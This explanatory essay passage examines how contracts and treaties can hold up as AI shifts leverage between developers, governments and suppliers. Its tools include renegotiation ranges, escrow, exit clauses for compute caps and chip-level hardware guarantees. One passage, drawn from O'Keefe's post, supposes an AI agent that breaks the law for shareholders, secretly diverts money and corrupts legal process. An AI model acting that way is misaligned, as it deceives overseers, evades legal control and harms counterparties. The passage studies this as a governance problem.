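| Terms indexed to a measurable quantity | Leverage changes gradually, at a pace nobody knows in advance |
| Milestone trigger with a named decider | One event would change what the deal is worth, and the parties may disagree about whether it has happened |
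| Equity stake | The rising party can't afford to pay now for the leverage it will gain |
| Take-or-pay commitment | A supplier fears hold-up once it has built something |
| Escrow | Nobody can make the stronger party pay later |
| Exit conditions | A party won't join an agreement that it can never leave |
| Outside verification | One side can't see whether the other is complying |
| Turning a promise into law | A voluntary promise lasts only as long as it is convenient |

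### Renegotiation with limits

Separate one-year deals give the developer 30 in the first year and 70 in the second, so neither side is stuck with old terms. But they don't protect the government in the second year, and they leave anyone who invests early exposed to hold-up.

A longer contract with a set date for renegotiation leads to the same terms as a shorter one if the renegotiation clause is open-ended. If the contract simply ends when talks fail, the parties bargain from fallbacks of 50 and 10, and the developer gets 70 because it can use all the leverage it has gained.

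The parties can instead agree in year one that the developer's new share must fall within a range, such as 50 to 60. The developer then gets at least as much as it could get alone, and the government keeps at least 40. The developer will want something in return for giving up the chance of 70. Shares of 45 in year one and 55 in year two would give it the same two-year total, 100, as separate deals.

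The government and the developer also need a method for choosing a figure within the range, especially if the range is wide. If they agreed only on a range of 50 to 90, the developer would get about 50 if the government made the final offer and about 90 if the developer did. Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), points out that a contract could assign in advance the right to make offers, though he knew of few that do.

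The most important choice is what happens if the talks fail. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, warns that a party may not get similarly favourable terms again if the other side's alternatives have improved by the time they renegotiate. He suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if there is no agreement. In the example, such a payment lowers the developer's disagreement payoff and raises the government's by the same amount:

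| If talks fail in year two | Developer's disagreement payoff | Government's disagreement payoff | Developer's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract ends | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| It ends and the developer pays 10 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| It ends and the developer pays 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| It ends and the developer pays 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

A payment of 40 would restore the original split. But if the developer can refuse to pay, the first row applies regardless of the contract's terms.

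Vague clauses can also fail in court. O'Keefe cites tribunals that have found no breach when parties negotiated but couldn't agree, because a duty to negotiate isn't a duty to agree. An American court refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had no way to measure those efforts. Under a more specific clause in a 1994 model agreement for exploration and production in Qatar, if a new law hurt the contractor's finances, the parties had to look for terms that preserved the contract's original economic balance.

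### Indexes, triggers and who decides

An index changes the terms without new talks by tying them to a measure such as revenue. For instance, the developer's share could start at 30 and rise by 10 each time its revenue doubles. If its disagreement payoff reaches 50 after two doublings, its share is also 50, which is just enough for it to stay. If the payoff reaches 50 after only one doubling, the developer gets 40 and leaves. An index works only as well as its measure tracks leverage, and revenue can track it poorly, as Anthropic's relationship with Amazon shows.

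Sometimes only one side knows a quantity, such as what a safety limit costs a developer. Hart describes a way to get an honest figure, proposed by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Suppose a coal mine's manager tells a power plant that her costs are 60, and the plant claims they are really 20. She pays a large fine to a third party, then decides whether to supply coal at 40, halfway between the two figures. If she agrees, she has shown that she lied, since she would lose money at a cost of 60, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant has to pay a fine of the same size. In theory, she tells the truth from the start. Hart knew of no real contract that works this way.

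A milestone trigger changes the terms when a specified event happens. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, which found that venture capital contracts often give investors voting or board control if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. If the start-up does very well, the investors give up most of their control rights. These triggers depend on figures that an outsider can check, whereas the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had no such figure.

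Naming an independent expert to decide disputes helps, but naming a particular person can be a mistake. O'Keefe notes that the person may have retired, died or developed a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises, so it is safer to name an institution that will appoint an expert.

Adding triggers can also make a contract worse. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More is Less*, argue that the terms for a listed event become a reference point in situations the contract doesn't mention. If a contract gives a developer 60 once its model passes a certain test, the developer may insist on 60 after a different breakthrough, even if the deal is worth much less to the government by then.

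### Flexibility and the party that invests first

Freedom to renegotiate lets the parties drop terms that have become wasteful, but it can also remove the protection that made one of them willing to invest. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* describes this trade-off by treating a contract as a list of outcomes that the parties haven't ruled out and can later bargain over freely. Shortening the list protects early investment that a longer list might discourage, but it may also exclude the outcome that turns out to be best.

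Consider again the supplier that would spend 60 on a data centre for one developer, creating 100. Now add a 30% chance that better chips arrive after construction, and that changing the design to fit them would raise the total to 130. If the parties split whatever is open to negotiation equally, they can expect these profits:

| Contract | Supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 80, no changes allowed | 20 | 20 |
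| Price and design both open | 54.5 − 60 = −5.5, so it doesn't build | 0 |
| Price of 80, design open | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The last contract is best for both the developer and the supplier, but it works only if they can agree on a new design without reopening the price. A developer that has to approve the new design could refuse unless the supplier lowers the price of everything. If they can't prevent this, they have to choose between the first two contracts. The supplier will build under the fully open contract only if the chance of better chips is at least two-thirds. Rapid technical change therefore makes loose contracts more attractive, as long as the investor gets a large enough share of the gain.

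Flexibility can also cause resentment. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this in the laboratory. A buyer valued a product at 20, and the seller's cost was usually 10 but sometimes 16. The buyer could choose a fixed price of about 10, but this lost the sale when the cost was 16. Alternatively, the buyer could choose a flexible contract and set a price of up to 16 once both sides knew the cost. Sellers could deliver worse quality, which cost them a little and the buyer a lot.

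Sellers with flexible contracts often cut quality when their costs were low and the buyer could have paid them more. They rarely did so under fixed prices, even though those prices left them with almost no profit. Buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more from it. If everyone cared only about money, sellers would never cut quality and buyers would always choose the flexible contract. Flexible contracts did better when buyers could explain beforehand how they would set the price, but the trade-off between flexibility and quality remained.

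The result is a reason to be careful with a range like 50 to 60. If the government can choose any figure in the range, a developer that gets 50 may feel cheated and cooperate grudgingly. Letting a formula or a neutral party set the figure would probably cause less resentment.

### Paying now for leverage that comes later

In the example where a cloud company's chips made the developer stronger, the developer could keep only 20 in year one. If it gave the cloud company equity, it could instead keep 40 that year and hand over a third of the 60 it would get in year two. Either way, the totals would be 80 for the developer and 120 for the cloud company.

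A stake is worth less if the managers can keep profits away from shareholders, for example by paying themselves large salaries. Votes give the investor some protection, but Hart explains that they also weaken the managers' incentive to develop new ideas, because the investor can block an idea until the managers give up part of the gain. Buying the whole company has limits too. A power plant gains little from buying a coal mine that only the current manager can run. Similarly, a cloud company that bought an AI developer might lose the researchers who made the developer valuable. A government that took a stake would have a conflict of interest, since it would profit from a company it regulates.

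The protection a supplier gets from a take-or-pay commitment, such as Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon, depends on what else the supplier could do with the capacity. In a model by Hart and John Moore, a borrower owes 80, and the lender could get 60 by seizing the assets. If the lender has no other way to collect, the borrower can threaten to default and bargain the debt down to about 60. Courts make this tactic harder for a developer that can pay, but they can't help the supplier much if the developer is nearly bankrupt.

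The lender may even destroy value. Suppose the borrower has only 40 this year but would earn 100 next year. The lender should wait and take part of the 100, but by then it will have no way to make the borrower pay, so it seizes the assets now and gets 60. For a compute supplier, the commitment would also offer the least protection if demand for AI fell, because the customer would struggle to pay just when the capacity became hard to rent to anyone else.

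Escrow makes it easier to collect a payment from a party that has become strong. The developer deposits 20 with a third party in year one and forfeits it to the government if it leaves the deal. This has the same effect as an enforceable payment of 20 in the renegotiation example, without relying on the developer to pay later. But a weak developer may not have much to deposit. If it gets 30 in year one and puts 20 in escrow, it has only 10 to spend that year, the same as without a deal. The third party must also be able to resist pressure from whichever side is stronger when the money is due.

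### O'Keefe's legal toolkit

O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, wrote his toolkit for people making agreements before advanced AI transforms the economy or the balance of power. These people don't know which future will happen, they can't list all the possible futures, and even a future they foresee may be very unfamiliar. He mainly recommends that they leave some binding decisions until later, when people know more, and set standards now for how to make those decisions.

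Apart from renegotiation, he discusses four tools:

- An option keeps an offer open. A government could pay a developer for the right to buy testing access at a set price at any time in the next five years. An option is limited because its holder can only accept or decline terms that someone wrote years earlier.
- Impossibility doctrines excuse a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract. Courts set a high bar. In one illustration, the Suez Canal closes, and a shipowner has to sail 13,000 miles instead of 10,000 for the same price. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes of circumstances, but O'Keefe cites a scholar who found that nobody had ever used it successfully in court.
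- Standards such as "best efforts" or "due professional skill" replace detailed instructions. Courts are more willing to enforce them when an industry has established practices to compare against, which may not be true of a new AI capability.
- Third-party resolution leaves disputes to an expert, a standing panel or an arbitrator. An expert is usually faster and cheaper, but arbitration awards are easier to enforce, including abroad.

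These tools are useful between companies that courts can still control, but less useful if AI makes one party too powerful for a court or makes it too hard for a court to find out what happened. O'Keefe raised this doubt himself in a later post, *Law-Following AI 3*. In its example, two AI companies consider an agreement to share profits, and one of them uses an AI agent that tries to maximize shareholder value and is willing to break the law. The agent could secretly earn money and send it straight to the shareholders, so that it never appears among the company's assets. It might also corrupt the legal process. The other company can foresee this, so it won't sign.

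The proposed remedy is for both companies to use only AI agents that obey the law and to let a neutral inspector check this in confidence. Neither could use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it. According to the post, the result probably wouldn't be watertight. The remedy also depends on inspectors predicting how an agent will behave after deployment, which is hard.

### Turning a promise into law

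A law can make a developer keep a promise once it no longer needs the government's goodwill, especially if the penalties grow with the company, as Europe's do. A fixed payment of 40 would stop mattering to a developer whose disagreement payoff had risen to 500.

Laws can also help governments make promises. Perez (2022) lists AI safety among the problems that need effort from successive governments, each of which is tempted to leave the burden to its successors. He argues that solving these problems requires a credible way to commit future governments as well as the current one.

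An ordinary law is only a partial solution, because the next legislature can repeal it. A developer that has become essential to the economy may be able to use that leverage to persuade legislators to do so. The legislature could make repeal harder, but that would also make any mistakes in the law harder to correct.

### When may a country leave?

Exit conditions matter most for agreements between states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines when countries that have agreed to cap training compute should raise the cap or end the agreement. It distinguishes leaving because the agreement has achieved its purpose from leaving because a country has changed its mind. None of the treaties it surveyed, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, set out criteria for leaving once the purpose is achieved. Their exit terms mostly deal with countries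 that want to withdraw early.

The paper compares seven approaches by how accurately they track the danger, how easily they can be verified, how much sovereignty they leave countries, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't measure whether AI has become safe. Developers can also prepare to speed up as soon as it expires. A test based on progress in safety research and society's preparedness would be more accurate, but experts don't agree on what it should contain.

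The paper therefore recommends imposing the cap immediately and settling the exit conditions later. A new organisation would propose conditions during a five-year term. If the countries still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left hard decisions until later, but it postponed the binding limits themselves, which the Montreal Protocol set in 1987.

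A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This clause is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The paper recommends leaving the clause out if there is no such country, partly because countries have disputed withdrawals before. The United Nations still doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

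The biggest weakness is what happens after five years. If the agreement expires unless the countries extend it, a country that expects to win a race can reject every proposed condition and wait, or demand major concessions for agreeing. Making the cap continue by default would shift this leverage to countries that want to keep the limits, but a country that expects to lead might then refuse to sign. The paper leaves the decision about when AI is safe enough for later, but the choice of default already favours one side.

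### Guarantees in the chips

Most of these terms require someone to check whether a party has complied. Outside evaluators and inspectors can do this, but inspection may reveal secrets, and how long a pause lasts can depend on the cost of monitoring. Even perfect verification only detects a rival's cheating, and the other country still has to respond to it.

Hardware might help both to verify compliance with an agreement and to enforce its terms. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would sit alongside an AI chip and make claims about the chip's behaviour that others could verify. In some versions, it would also enforce rules that the parties had agreed on. A country that accepted such chips while it was weak would find it harder to break its promise once it was strong, because the limits would already be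 in its data centres. This directly addresses the commitment problem, whereas most contract terms rely on the stronger party to pay, negotiate or obey a ruling later.

Aarne and Petrie think rival states would eventually need an international body to approve a design, oversee production and track the relevant chips and data centres. States that didn't trust one another could develop the design together or each supply overlapping parts of it. The system wouldn't cover every chip, but Aarne and Petrie expect it could still govern the most powerful models, which need many chips.

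They acknowledge that existing commercial security designs probably aren't good enough for this purpose, and that reaching a very high level of assurance would take time. Leverage could shift a great deal while the countries were still building and testing the system. Countries would also have to deal with the powerful chips they already own.

An even harder problem is that the rules can't stay fixed. Aarne and Petrie say that the countries should monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that determine which chips the system covers. The countries must decide who can approve a change and which rules apply if they disagree. If the old rules lapse without agreement, the rising country regains its leverage, just as the developer did under an open-ended renegotiation clause. If the old rules continue, that country has a strong reason to build chips without the device, and the guarantee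 lasts only until it can make enough of those chips.
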